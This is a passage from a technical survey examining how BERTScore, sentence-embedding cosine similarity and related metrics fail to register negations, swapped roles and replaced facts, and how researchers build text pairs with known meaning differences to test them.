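| a car "still running in the driveway" is "still in the driveway" | 299 | 49 | 71 |
| "5ft 11in tall" becomes "about 1,80 metres in size" | 124 | 551 | 528 |
| "the majority of staff are men" becomes "the men predominate among the staff" | 77 | 525 | 553 |

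BERTScore ranked both replacements and the deletion in the top quarter and the two faithful translations near the bottom. Zhang and colleagues picked these cases for their disagreement, so the cases show that such errors occur but not how often. Across all the translations in their main tests, BERTScore agreed with human ratings better than BLEU did.

Hanna and Bojar investigated when BERTScore fails. Their most informative test used a dataset with three English versions of each German sentence: a faulty machine translation, a human-corrected version of it, and an independent human translation. They ran the test twice, using a different correct version as the reference each time. BERTScore passed if it scored the other correct version above the faulty one.

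| Error in the machine translation | Passed, independent translation as reference | Passed, corrected version as reference |
|---|---|---|
| wrong word | 98.2% | 46.2% |
| missing word | 97.0% | 46.3% |
| wrong word order | 97.0% | 44.4% |
| untranslated word | 100% | 72.7% |

When the reference is the independent translation, the two candidates differ mainly in the errors, and BERTScore nearly always scores the correct one higher. When the reference is the corrected version, the faulty candidate is a near copy of it, while the correct candidate has different wording. BERTScore then scores the faulty translation higher about half the time, whether the error is a wrong word or a missing one. BLEU did worse for every type of error, passing fewer than 50% of the tests with the independent reference and fewer than 13% of those with the corrected version.

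A second dataset suggests that a single error can have little effect on BERTScore. It contains sentences by learners of English that several annotators had corrected independently. Hanna and Bojar used rescaled scores to compare different versions of each sentence with one annotator's correction. On average, a second annotator's full correction scored 0.850, the same text with one error left in scored 0.841, and a third annotator's full correction scored 0.865. The score therefore differed more between the two correct versions than between the versions with and without the error. Most of these errors are grammatical, so the figures are only indirect evidence about changes in meaning.

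The third dataset covers specific linguistic difficulties in translation. BERTScore scored the correct translation above every faulty one in 75.5% of cases, compared with 36.2% for BLEU. It did so every time when the error was a misread ambiguous word, but only 42.9% of the time when the error involved function words, the short grammatical words that link the others. Some categories had very few examples, so these percentages are imprecise.

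Rony and colleagues replaced names in sentences, such as "Germany" with "England", and asked three people to rate whether the result was semantically correct. BERTScore's correlation with these ratings was only 0.07. This result is hard to interpret, because if nearly all the edited sentences are wrong, the ratings vary little and no metric can correlate strongly with them. To avoid this problem, a second test replaced each adjective once with a synonym and once with an antonym, such as "different" with "unlike" and then with "same". BERTScore's correlation was still only 0.11, compared with 0.06 for BLEU and 0.23 for the researchers' own metric.

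### Dropped words, negation and truncation

*Pre-trained language models evaluating themselves* (Koch, Aßenmacher and Heumann, 2022) uses a simpler design than the translation tests, in which the correct and faulty candidates usually both differ from the reference. It compares damaged copies of 2,000 news texts with the originals, so an undamaged copy should score 1. Deleting more words at random lowered BERTScore steadily, almost to zero. Shuffling all the words left it above 0.2 but lowered BLEU nearly to zero. Random sentence pairs have raw BERTScores well above these values, so the reported scores must be rescaled ones.

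Koch and colleagues also deleted one part of speech at a time, and BERTScore was consistently higher than BLEU. The difference was clearest for determiners such as "the", whose loss usually has little effect on the meaning. The metrics showed no such consistent pattern for nouns, verbs and adjectives.

Negating the sentences reduced BERTScore only to between 0.81 and 0.86 on average, about the same as BLEU. Koch and colleagues considered this drop far too small for such a severe change, but acknowledged that they had no human ratings to show how large it should be. Their negation software was experimental and may have negated only part of a long news sentence, which could explain some of the high scores.

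He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) set a lower standard in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*. A metric passed one of their stress tests if its average score kept falling as they added more of an error. BERTScore passed the negation test, which is compatible with Koch and colleagues' result because even small drops were enough to pass.

BERTScore's F1 failed to fall when He and colleagues cut words from the end of news summaries. For each of 100 articles, they compared one human summary with ten others. As they cut more words, recall fell, as expected, but precision rose. They suggest that different people's summaries of an article agree more at the beginning than at the end. Cutting the end would then remove the tokens with the weakest matches and raise the average match score of the rest.

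The same cuts did lower the score on translations, where the candidate and the reference were much more alike. Whether a deletion lowers BERTScore thus depends on how well the deleted words had matched the reference. He and colleagues advise reporting precision, recall and F1 together, or giving recall more weight. Recall alone is not enough, since it failed a test in which the "summary" was a copy of the source text.

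### Edits that BERTScore penalises too much

Small edits can have large effects on BERTScore. Huang and Baldwin (2023), in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, used programs to search for minor changes to German-to-English translations that would lower a metric's score by more than one standard deviation. For BERTScore, a program that mostly replaced and inserted words found such a change for about 99% of translations, while one that only deleted words found one for 38–44%.

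People then rated a sample of the edited translations. The researchers tested 36 combinations of metric, dataset and type of edit, and BERTScore was one of the three metrics. In 25 of the combinations, the metric's score fell significantly more than the human ratings did.

The two studies chose their edits differently, which helps explain why this result seems to contradict the evidence that BERTScore barely reacts to a changed fact. Huang and Baldwin kept only edits that caused a large drop, whereas the embeddings are least sensitive to edits such as a changed weekday or a reversed verb. They also measured drops relative to the usual spread of scores, which is narrow for raw BERTScore, so a small absolute drop can count as large. Together, the results suggest that the size of the drop, whether large or small, is a poor guide to how much the meaning has changed.

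### Newer evidence and newer encoders

Most of these tests date from 2019 to 2023 and used BERT, RoBERTa or similar models. In Baral's 2026 test on statutes, scores from the BERTScore variants also changed only slightly when edits reversed legal force. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* likewise warns that metrics of this kind can penalise a reversed negation or dropped content too lightly.

A better encoder, the model that produces the embeddings, could in principle help. *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation* (2026) notes that the performance of such metrics depends on the model and on which of its representations they use. Zhang and colleagues had already found some support for this when they used a BERT model further trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. With that model, BERTScore's correlation with human ratings rose for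 all seven source languages, but by at most 0.03.

Developers can also swap in a newer model without changing the rest of the method. One recent package, *modern_bert_score*, uses ModernBERT, a 2024 successor to BERT, and keeps the options for idf weighting and rescaling. A model that separated "increases" from "decreases" more clearly would give them a lower cosine in the matrix above. If that cosine were 0.50 instead of 0.93, the eight-word sentence would score 0.92. But averaging would still dilute the difference in a longer text. In a 100-word text, that word would lower the score by only about 0.005.

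## How the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings responds

A sentence embedding represents a whole text as one list of numbers, whereas BERTScore compares texts token by token. Comparing two embedded texts takes a single cosine, so searching millions of documents requires little computation. The cosine has to reflect every difference between the texts in a single number, and the model's training largely determines which differences lower it most.

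### From a text to one embedding

The process starts as in BERTScore, with an encoder such as BERT producing an embedding for every token. Pooling then turns these into one embedding for the text. The most common method is mean pooling, which averages the n token embeddings:

s = (x₁ + x₂ + ... + xₙ) / n

Other models use the embedding of one special token. In BERT-type models, this is the first token. In models built on large language models, which process text from left to right, it is usually the last, because only the last token's embedding can reflect the whole text. Many models then normalise the embedding, dividing it by its length so that every text's embedding has length 1. The cosine of two normalised embeddings is the sum of the products of their matching numbers.

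A small edit to a long text can have little effect on cosine similarity. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using SONAR, an embedding model, and a 44-word sentence about grants for scholars. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96. When one of the two sentences contained a negation, the cosine was higher, at 0.98.

### What training rewards

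In a plain average of BERT's token embeddings, a full stop has the same weight as a noun. Developers therefore train sentence-embedding models further on pairs of related texts. As Nikolaev and Padó (2023) explain in *Representation biases in sentence transformers*, the original Sentence-BERT (2019) was trained on pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other. Later models were trained on more than a billion pairs collected from the web, including Reddit conversations and duplicate questions.

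Most of these later models use contrastive training. The model receives a batch of many pairs and has to pick out each text's partner from all the candidates in the batch. For a text a with partner p, the loss is

loss = −log [ e^(cos(a, p)/τ) / Σ e^(cos(a, c)/τ) ]

The sum runs over every candidate c, including p, and τ is a small constant, such as 0.05, that magnifies the differences between cosines. Training lowers the loss by moving a closer to its partner and further from the other candidates.

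Suppose a is "drug A increases the effect of drug B", and its partner is the faithful rewording, with a cosine of 0.90. If the other 255 candidates come from unrelated conversations and have cosines of 0.10, the loss is about 0.00003, and the model learns almost nothing more from this pair. If the batch also contained the altered sentence, with "decreases", at a cosine of 0.95, the loss would be about 1.31, and training would push that sentence's embedding away from a's. But random batches seldom contain such a sentence, so the model can usually keep the loss low just by recognising the topic. Some developers add difficult wrong candidates, known as hard negatives, which can teach the model to distinguish sentences that differ in similar ways.

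### Topic in human ratings

Developers often test these models against human ratings of similarity, and the usual rating scale also gives higher scores to texts that share a topic. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives a version of the scale that runs from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means the texts are on different topics, 0.2 means they share a topic but little else, 0.6 means they are roughly equivalent but differ in important information, and 1 means they are completely equivalent. The scale has no separate score for sentences that contradict each other.

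*Semantic Similarity as a Window into Vector- and Graph-Based Metrics* (Leung, Wein and Schneider, 2022) compared several metrics with human similarity ratings on 1,138 sentence pairs. Sentence-BERT scores correlated more strongly with the ratings than BERTScore did (0.80 versus 0.67). Sentence-BERT was also much better at identifying unrelated sentences, averaging 0.28 on 198 pairs that people had rated completely dissimilar, compared with 0.89 for BERTScore.

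However, only two of the test pairs involved negation, so a metric could do well without handling it. Leung and colleagues therefore built 20 more pairs from medical and biological texts, each with a negated sentence and its positive version. Sentence-BERT gave these an average of 0.88, barely below its 0.90 for paraphrases, even though its training data had included contradictory sentences. By contrast, the human raters gave "You should do it" and "You should never do it" only 1 out of 5.

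### Nouns, verbs and roles

Nikolaev and Padó measured which parts of a sentence affect the cosine most. They generated sentences from templates, so that they knew which words any two sentences shared, and used linear regression to predict the cosine from the shared parts. They tested two sentence-embedding models, based on MPNet and DistilRoBERTa, and plain BERT with mean pooling.

The template most relevant to the running example was "The [subject] [adverb] [verb] the [object]", with nouns such as "cat", "teacher" and "planet" and verbs such as "chases" and "remembers". It produced 672 sentences and 225,456 pairs. The table shows how many standard deviations the cosine rose when two sentences shared each part.

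| What the two sentences share | MPNet | DistilRoBERTa | Plain BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverb | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Verb | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Subject only | 1.44 | 1.45 | 0.75 |
| Object only | 1.31 | 1.45 | 0.69 |
| Both nouns, in swapped roles | 2.85 | 2.98 | 1.39 |
| Both nouns, in the same roles | 2.98 | 3.08 | 1.60 |

These figures also predict the effect of an edit. With MPNet, changing the verb lowers the cosine by 0.73 standard deviations, and changing the object lowers it by 1.54 (2.98 − 1.44). Replacing an entity therefore has about twice the effect of replacing a relation. Swapping the roles, so that the cat chases the teacher instead of the reverse, lowers the cosine by only 0.13. The contrast is stronger for DistilRoBERTa, with drops of 0.42 for the verb, 1.63 for the object and 0.10 for the swap.

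The pattern also appeared in simpler sentences, such as "The cat quickly vanishes". There, a shared subject raised MPNet's cosine by 2.26 standard deviations, a shared verb by 0.74, and a shared punctuation mark (a full stop or an exclamation mark) by 0.24. In plain BERT, a shared punctuation mark raised the cosine by 0.84, more than a shared verb did.

Nikolaev and Padó then added long phrases to the subject, such as "that my brother saw yesterday". In plain BERT, sharing this phrase mattered more to similarity than sharing both main nouns. In MPNet it mattered less than half as much, which suggests that sentence-embedding models have learned to emphasize the main participants. This is useful for identifying what a text is about, but a detail in a subordinate phrase can also decide whether a claim is true.

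Another template put a noun in the predicate, as in "abandoning the plan was a big mistake". This noun had slightly more influence than the verbal subject (0.99 versus 0.82 standard deviations), so nouns seem to matter even when they are not subjects or objects. A last test used sentences with three participants, such as "The cat secretly sells the dog to the rat". A regression that included the number of shared nouns explained 0.744 of the variation, and adding the nouns' positions raised this only to 0.745.

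The size of the noun effect depends partly on the word lists, since a planet and a teacher may differ more than two verbs do. Nikolaev and Padó repeated the tests with other words and got similar results, but they did not try synonyms or negation. In sentences with three verbs and three objects, the gap was much smaller (0.93 for nouns and 0.78 for verbs with MPNet). They suspect the bias comes from the training pairs, because people in a conversation keep mentioning the same people and things while saying different things about them. They did not test this by training a model on other pairs.

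Role swaps can also produce overly high scores in sentences that weren't artificially constructed. Leung and colleagues found a pair in which one sentence defined the conditional probability of A given B and the other defined that of B given A. People rated the pair's similarity at 3 out of 5, while its Sentence-BERT embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.99.

### Sentences and their negations

Cao studied negation in ten embedding models. Eight were recent general-purpose models from the GTE, BGE, E5 and mxbai families, and two were older, including the MPNet model that Nikolaev and Padó had used. Cao took sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, negated the first sentence of each pair with the software from *This is not correct!*, and checked whether the original sentence was closer to its negation or to the second sentence.

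People rated the similarity of "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" at 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. All nine models in this example scored the first sentence's negation at least as close to it as the paraphrase. BGE's medium-sized model gave the paraphrase 0.88 and the negation 0.96, while one E5 model gave both 0.95.

Cao then sorted all the pairs into five bands by human rating. In the lowest band, from 0 to 0.2, a sentence was closer to its own negation than to the other sentence in 99.27% of cases, averaged over the models. This is not necessarily a mistake, because the two sentences in such a pair share at most a topic. In the fourth band, from 0.6 to 0.8, the figure was 51.57%, so a sentence was about as likely to be closer to its negation as to a text that people consider roughly equivalent.

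The top band, from 0.8 to 1, is the most relevant test because its pairs are close to faithful pairs. The paraphrase was closer in 77.25% of these cases, and the negation was at least as close in the rest. Cao also gives 77.25% as the average accuracy of the eight newer models on separate test data, so it is unclear whether the figure describes both sets. On the test data, accuracy ranged from 71% for the older MPNet model to 84% for mxbai.

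A harder test, SemAntoNeg, combines negations with antonyms. For example, the right match for "the drug is safe" might be "the drug is not dangerous". The model chooses among three candidates, so guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. The eight newer models averaged 58.6% accuracy, and the two older ones averaged 33.3%.

### Separating meaning from wording

Cao's comparison favours the negation, because the negation copies nearly all of the original's wording and the paraphrase does not. A model could fail the test because it cannot represent negation or because it gives too much weight to wording. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tried to separate these explanations using 20 short instructions with four variants each. Two variants kept the meaning and two reversed or broke it. In each pair, one variant had wording close to the original and the other did not.

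In natural writing, reversals tend to stay close to the original wording, while restatements tend to depart from it. When Frias compared variants of these two kinds, the AUC was 0 in 13 of 18 tests, meaning every reversal scored higher than every restatement. When Frias compared only variants with similar word overlap, the AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.82, depending on the model and task. The two strongest models, from the BGE and mxbai families, reached AUCs of 0.79 to 0.90 at telling complete reversals from closely worded paraphrases.

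Some models do represent a reversal of meaning, but a change in wording usually has a larger effect on the cosine. Other models hardly represent the reversal, including one in the study that stayed at chance. The ranking of models is uncertain because the test had only ten pairs of each type per task and one person assigned the labels. In one longer instruction, changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" kept most of the wording the same and left a cosine of 0.96 between the two versions.

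In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026) controlled the size of the edit differently, by inserting either "not" or an article such as "the" at random places in English and Dutch sentences. If a model responds to meaning, "not" should lower the cosine more than the article does. They measured the overlap between the two distributions of cosines, from 0 (complete separation) to 1 (no difference).

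The overlap was only 0.02 for a Dutch model on very short descriptions of job skills, but 0.29 on ordinary Dutch web text. For LaBSE, a multilingual model, it rose from 0.36 on short English sentences to 0.56 on English web text of all lengths. This supports the view that the effect of a negation is harder to detect in longer text. However, random insertion often produces ungrammatical sentences, which may affect the embeddings unpredictably.

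The overlap for MPNet was at least 0.95 on nearly every dataset, but this result is doubtful. Many of the cosines were close to −1, which would mean that inserting a single article almost reversed the embedding's direction. Keuren and colleagues attribute this to the model's sensitivity to word position. In other studies, MPNet models gave cosines of about 0.8 to 0.9 after much larger edits, so a fault in the setup seems at least as likely.

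### Giving more weight to negation

A difference can be clearly present in two embeddings and still have little effect on their cosine. For two embeddings u and v of length 1, the distance between them depends only on the cosine:

|u − v|² = |u|² + |v|² − 2(u · v) = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026), a study of models that match text with images, found that adding "not" to a concept moved its text embedding by 31% of the embedding's length. The shifts for different concepts pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62 between them. If both embeddings have length 1, a shift of 0.31 gives a cosine of 1 − 0.31²/2, or about 0.95, so a concept and its negation score almost as high as two identical texts despite the consistent shift.

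Cao's remedy is to increase the weight of the dimensions that register negation. It needs sets of three texts: an original T, a paraphrase P and a negation N. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so the difference between cos(T, P) and cos(T, N) is also such a sum. Cao averages each dimension's contribution to this difference over the training examples and divides by the largest average. With v as the result for dimension k, the weight is proportional to

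wₖ = e^(a × vₖ)

The constant a controls how strongly the weights differ, and setting a = 0 leaves the embeddings unchanged. The program multiplies each dimension of both embeddings by its weight and then computes their cosine similarity.

An invented example with three dimensions shows the effect. Suppose the first mainly reflects topic, the second negation and the third wording:

| Text | Embedding | Cosine with original | Cosine after weighting |
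|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.95, 0.20, 0.24) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrase | (0.95, 0.20, −0.24) | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Negation | (0.95, −0.20, 0.24) | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The dimensions contribute 0, 0.08 and −0.115 to the difference between the two cosines. With a = 0.7, their weights are 1, 2.01 and 0.36, and the paraphrase now scores higher. In real embeddings, a single dimension does not correspond this neatly to one property.

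The weights raised the newer models' average accuracy on the simple negation test from 77.3% to 81.9%, while their correlation with human ratings fell by about one point out of 100. The same weights raised accuracy on SemAntoNeg by only 2.4 points. Weights learned from 200 SemAntoNeg examples raised accuracy there from 59% to 74%, and using 1,000 examples added little more. The best model in the study, which has seven billion parameters, improved from 82% to 87%.

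These gains suggest that the models had already encoded much of the information, since Cao did not retrain them. The weak transfer from one negation test to the other suggests that the useful dimensions depend on the type of edit. A developer would therefore need examples of the errors they want to catch. Cao did not try the method on replaced entities or swapped roles.

In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) also found that the cosine can miss shared information. They represented the same sentences in several ways, including the average of the token embeddings and the special token at the start. In ELECTRA, these two embeddings of a sentence had a cosine near zero, yet they did about equally well on many language tasks. A program that had learned to recognise sentence structure from one type could also find it in the other.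 In RoBERTa, the two embeddings had a high cosine but performed very differently. These encoders had no sentence-level training, and a similarity metric would normally pool both texts in the same way, so the results are better evidence of what embeddings contain than of how often a metric fails.

### Eighteen measures on the same edits

In *How Small Transformation Expose the Weakness of Semantic Similarity Measures* (2025), Nikiema, Djiré and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg compared sentence embeddings with other metrics on one set of edits. They tested 18 measures on computer code and on short descriptions of programming tasks from the website Stack Overflow. Software edited the descriptions, and people checked a sample of 163 pairs for each type of edit.

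The study labels its text categories inconsistently. For example, "S2" means unrelated texts in the description of the data, negation in the discussion of the results, and antonyms in a later table. The scores help identify the categories. A measure that ignores word order gives S4 a perfect 1.00, which fits shuffled words, and the embedding models score S6 close to 0, which fits unrelated texts. The table below uses this interpretation, which agrees with the discussion of the results.

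| Measure | Synonyms | Negation | Antonyms | Shuffled words | French translation | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| BERTScore | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| MiniLM embeddings | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| MPNet embeddings | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
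| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.07 |

In Leung and colleagues' tests, sentence embeddings distinguished unrelated texts far more clearly than BERTScore did. But three of the four embedding models gave negated texts a higher average similarity than texts with synonyms. The models did somewhat better with antonyms, which three of the four scored below synonyms. By contrast, when the researchers prompted GPT-4o, a large language model, to rate the pairs, it gave synonyms 0.72, negations 0.29 and antonyms 0.25.

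The synonym edits scored only 0.44 on BLEU and the negations 0.79, so the synonym edits must have changed much more of the wording. The high scores for negation therefore have the same two possible explanations as in Cao's test.

### Euclidean distance as an alternative

Nikiema and colleagues also attribute much of the problem to cosine similarity. They report that replacing it with Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two embeddings, improved results by 24–66% for CodeBERT, an encoder for computer code.

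For embeddings of length 1, Euclidean distance gives the same ranking as cosine similarity. Because |u − v|² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v), a higher cosine always means a smaller distance, so an altered text that has a higher cosine with the reference than a faithful one is also closer to it in distance. Any threshold on one scale has an exact equivalent on the other.

CodeBERT's embeddings need not have length 1, so their lengths could in principle add information that cosine similarity ignores, but the study's averages suggest that they do not. Here the researchers converted the distances into similarities, so higher values again mean more similar programs.

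| Second program in the pair | Same behaviour? | Cosine | Euclidean similarity | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy with renamed variables or other surface changes | yes | 0.998 | 0.688 | 31% |
| Same task in another programming language | yes | 0.992 | 0.595 | 40% |
| Copy with changed operators or control flow | no | 0.999 | 0.758 | 24% |
| Solution to a different problem | no | 0.966 | 0.331 | 66% |

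The reported improvement of 24–66% is the drop in scores for programs that behave differently, but scores for equivalent programs also fell, by 31–40%. The four categories rank in the same order on both scales, and an altered copy still scores higher than an equivalent program (0.758 compared with 0.688). A second code model, GraphCodeBERT, shows the same pattern, with 0.615 for altered copies and 0.531 for equivalent programs.

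Nikiema and colleagues suggest that Euclidean distance helps because it keeps information about the embeddings' lengths. The dot product also depends on length, so it should help too, but its scores in their table are identical to the cosines. The new scale spreads the values out, much as baseline rescaling does for BERTScore. This could help someone who needs a fixed threshold such as 0.8, but it does not help distinguish altered code from equivalent code.

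For the text embeddings, Euclidean distance made almost no difference. The best alternative, Jaccard similarity (a measure of overlap between sets), lowered the scores of negated, antonym and shuffled texts by 20–25%. The study does not give the scores for synonyms, so the lower values could again reflect a change of scale.

Frias found the same kind of mistake in a software project that projected normalised embeddings into a curved, hyperbolic space before measuring distances. All the points were the same distance from the centre, so the new distance depended only on the cosine and the ranking stayed the same. To change a ranking, a method has to use information that the cosine of the two finished embeddings leaves out, or weight the dimensions differently, as Cao does.

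### Looking beyond the finished embeddings

The distance-to-distance ratio uses the embeddings from before and after the model takes context into account. Qureshi, Rice and Wolpert (2026), in *Distance-to-Distance Ratio*, first compare the tokens at matching positions in the two texts as they enter the model, and keep the largest distance. They do the same with the tokens' final embeddings, and divide:

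DDR = largest distance before context / largest distance after context

Each distance is √(2 − 2 cos), the Euclidean distance between embeddings of length 1. If a synonym replaces a word, the context should bring the two versions closer together, making the second distance small and the ratio high. An unsuitable word should stay further away and give a lower ratio. Using the largest distance instead of an average also avoids some of the dilution in long texts.

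Qureshi and colleagues tested this on 500 passages from *Dracula* and *The Hacker Crackdown*, averaging 46 words. They replaced one, two or three words in each passage with either synonyms or random words. With mean pooling and one replaced word, the scores for the two kinds of edit were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.94 across passages. The correlation for the ratio was 0.47, and the synonym versions generally scored higher. The ratio's correlation rose to 0.67 with three replaced words. They also measured the gap between the two sets of scores, but the gaps for the ratio and the cosine are not comparable because the two measures have different scales.

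The random words often made the sentence ungrammatical. In one passage, "Police treasure good relations" became "Police treasure than relations". An antonym would fit the context much better and could produce a ratio similar to a synonym's, but the study did not test this. The method also requires both texts to have the same number of tokens, which rules out most deletions and faithful rewordings.

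Leung and colleagues tested an alternative, S2MATCH, which turns each sentence into a graph of its concepts and their roles and then compares the graphs. It gave the two definitions of conditional probability 0.39, where Sentence-BERT had given 0.99, so it was sensitive to the swapped roles. But it scored negated pairs at 0.92 on average and paraphrases at only 0.74, partly because sentences with the same meaning but different structures often produced different graphs.

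## Building text pairs whose difference in meaning is known

To test a metric, researchers need pairs of texts for which they already know whether the meaning is the same. People can label pairs by hand, but this is expensive, and the labelers may disagree about what counts as similar. Many researchers therefore deliberately change the content of an existing text.

### Keeping wording and meaning apart

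A test needs both pairs that differ in meaning and pairs that don't, and the amount of shared wording should not predict which kind a pair is. The table below gives four candidates for the reference "drug A increases the effect of drug B", with their ROUGE-1 F1 in brackets.

| | Wording close to the reference | Wording far from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | drug A boosts the effect of drug B (0.88) | drug B works more strongly when taken with drug A (0.44) |
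| Changed meaning | drug A decreases the effect of drug B (0.88) | drug B works more weakly when taken with drug A (0.44) |

ROUGE-1 would look perfect in a test that compared only "boosts" with "works more weakly", and worse than guessing in one that compared only "works more strongly" with "decreases". We would learn little from either result about how ROUGE-1 responds to meaning, because the score depends on the wording in both. A test with all four sentences would show that ROUGE-1 cannot distinguish the altered sentences from the faithful ones. Frias used this four-sentence design, whereas Chen and Eger used only the second, harder pairing.

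### Editing words by rule

The simplest way to alter a text is to have a program drop a word, swap two words, insert a negation or substitute one word for another. This takes little effort, and the researcher knows exactly which words changed. But the program can't check whether the meaning changed too. If it drops "of" from the running example, the sentence is ungrammatical but readers will still understand it. If it swaps the drugs in "drug A interacts with drug B", the new sentence means the same as the old one. A test that labelled these pairs as different in meaning would penalise a metric for correctly giving them a high score.

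In *Perceptual Models of Machine-Edited Text*, Merkhofer, Mendoza and colleagues (2021) ran six editing programs on sentences from scientific abstracts and Reddit posts, and collected 14,400 human judgements of the results. Each judge saw two edited versions of a sentence and chose either the one that better preserved the meaning or the one that looked more machine-altered. Some comparisons of the second kind included the unedited original.

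| Editing program | Won comparisons on meaning (abstracts / Reddit) | Looked less altered than the original (abstracts / Reddit) |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces 1–3 characters with similar-looking ones | 79% / 88% | 0% / 1% |
| Replaces one word with a paraphrase | 74% / 64% | 4% / 3% |
| Translates into Portuguese and back | 55% / 57% | 21% / 10% |

The character edits were the easiest to spot next to the original, but they damaged the meaning least. Conversely, Merkhofer and colleagues point out that transposing the digits of a scientific measurement can destroy its meaning without readers noticing. The percentages only compare the programs with each other, so they do not measure how often the meaning survived.

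Clumsy edits cause a different problem, because a method can separate ungrammatical altered texts from fluent faithful ones by fluency alone. *SugarCrepe* (2023), a test for models that match images with captions, calls earlier benchmarks of this kind "hackable". For each type of edit, a human rater compared 100 altered captions from two earlier benchmarks with new ones from SugarCrepe. When the edit replaced a word, the rater found the new caption more sensible in 29 cases and the old one in 11, with 60 ties. The difference was larger for swaps, where the new set had 68% more sensible captions and 46% more fluent ones.

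A language model can write fluent altered sentences, but Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sentence Smith* that prompting gives too little control over what changes. Like Wei and colleagues, they instead edit a graph of the content and then have a model turn the graph into text.

### Editing a graph of facts

Wei and colleagues presented *Semantic-KG* at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025. Their program starts with a knowledge graph that stores each fact as a triple of source entity, relation and target entity. It picks an entity at random and works outwards through its neighbours to sample a small part of the graph. To keep the sample varied, it is less likely to pick a type of entity, such as a person, that it has already visited.

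Suppose the program has sampled three facts:

- drug A – targets – protein P
- drug A – increases effect – drug B
- drug B – treats – disease D

A text based on this graph might read "Drug A targets protein P and increases the effect of drug B, which treats disease D." The next table shows how each type of edit could change it.

| Edit | Change to the graph | Possible text |
|---|---|---|
| Entity deletion | remove protein P and its link | Drug A increases the effect of drug B, which treats disease D. |
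| Entity replacement | replace drug B with drug C | Drug A targets protein P and increases the effect of drug C, which treats disease D. |
| Relation deletion | remove the link between the drugs | Drug A targets protein P. Drug B treats disease D. |
| Relation replacement | change "increases effect" to "decreases effect" | Drug A targets protein P and decreases the effect of drug B, which treats disease D. |

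Replacing drug B changes two facts, because the new drug takes over all of B's links. Deletions must not leave any entity without a link, so the program could not delete drug A, which is protein P's only neighbour, and the only relation it could delete is the one between the two drugs. In the real datasets, the program applies one type of edit to each graph, but the number of edits varies at random from one to 70% of the number of entities. An altered text can therefore differ from the original in several facts.

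GPT-4o then turns each graph into text. It must include every fact, preserve the direction of each relation and copy the entities' names exactly, but it may rephrase the relations. Two texts based on the original graph form a faithful pair. One of these texts and a text based on the edited graph form an altered pair.

Because GPT-4o writes every text from scratch, the altered text is not a near copy of the original. The wording in both kinds of pair varies for much the same reasons, which removes most of the bias found in word-level editing. But deletions still make a text shorter, and replacing an entity still changes a name that would otherwise appear word for word in both texts. A metric that only counts shared words can detect these differences, which may partly explain why such metrics did comparatively well on entity edits.

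### Rebuilding the graph from the text

Next, the program checks that each text matches its graph. GPT-4o lists the entities in the text and then, using a list of permitted relations, extracts the facts that connect them. The program keeps the text only if these facts exactly match those in the graph, ignoring differences in capitalisation, word endings and minor words such as "the". If GPT-4o took "which treats disease D" to refer to drug A, the program would discard the text, even if most people would read it correctly.

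Most texts appear to fail this check. Wei and colleagues report about 24,000 calls to GPT-4o per dataset. Each attempt takes three calls, one to write the text and two to read it, so they made roughly 8,000 attempts per dataset, but the final datasets contain only 496 to 1,032 texts each. The success rate also drops for graphs with more than 12 facts, so the texts that pass are probably simpler and clearer than the average GPT-4o text.

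| Source graph | Subject | Texts | Average facts per original graph | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | general knowledge from Wikidata | 501 | 11–12 | 141–159 |
| FinDKG | finance and economics | 496 | 5–7 | 100–120 |
| Globi | interactions between species | 660 | 13 | 190–206 |
| Oregano | drugs, genes and diseases | 1,032 | 8–12 | 87–124 |

The ranges cover the averages for the four types of edit. The word counts may combine both texts in a pair. In a separate analysis, the texts averaged 48 distinct words, with a ratio of distinct to total words of 0.67, which implies a length of only about 70 words. The difference matters because an edit has less effect in a longer text.

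People also checked 100 texts, half from original graphs and half from edited ones. One person judged whether each text conveyed all the facts in its graph and nothing else, and found 99% correct. Two others rated how natural the texts sounded, and both considered 75% natural. The first check supports the claim that the texts match their graphs, but neither check shows whether people would agree that the texts in an altered pair differ in meaning.

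The automatic check is also fallible, because the same model writes and reads the texts and could make the same mistake twice. Two examples in the prompt for Codex contain mistakes. In one, the graph records Count Brandenburg as the child of Frederick William II of Prussia, but the sample text makes Frederick William the child. In the other, Norway's shared border with Russia becomes a diplomatic relationship. If GPT-4o copied the first mistake in one text but not in another, and interpreted both as the same fact, the check could accept two contradictory texts as a "faithful" pair.

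The check can also miss additions, because the writing prompt lets GPT-4o add information that clarifies a relationship, while the reading step only looks for relations on the list. One example text in the reading prompt for Oregano ends by advising caution with a drug, which no relation on the list can express. The 99% result suggests that errors and additions are rare in the final texts, but it comes from one person's judgements.

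### Editing a graph of one sentence's meaning

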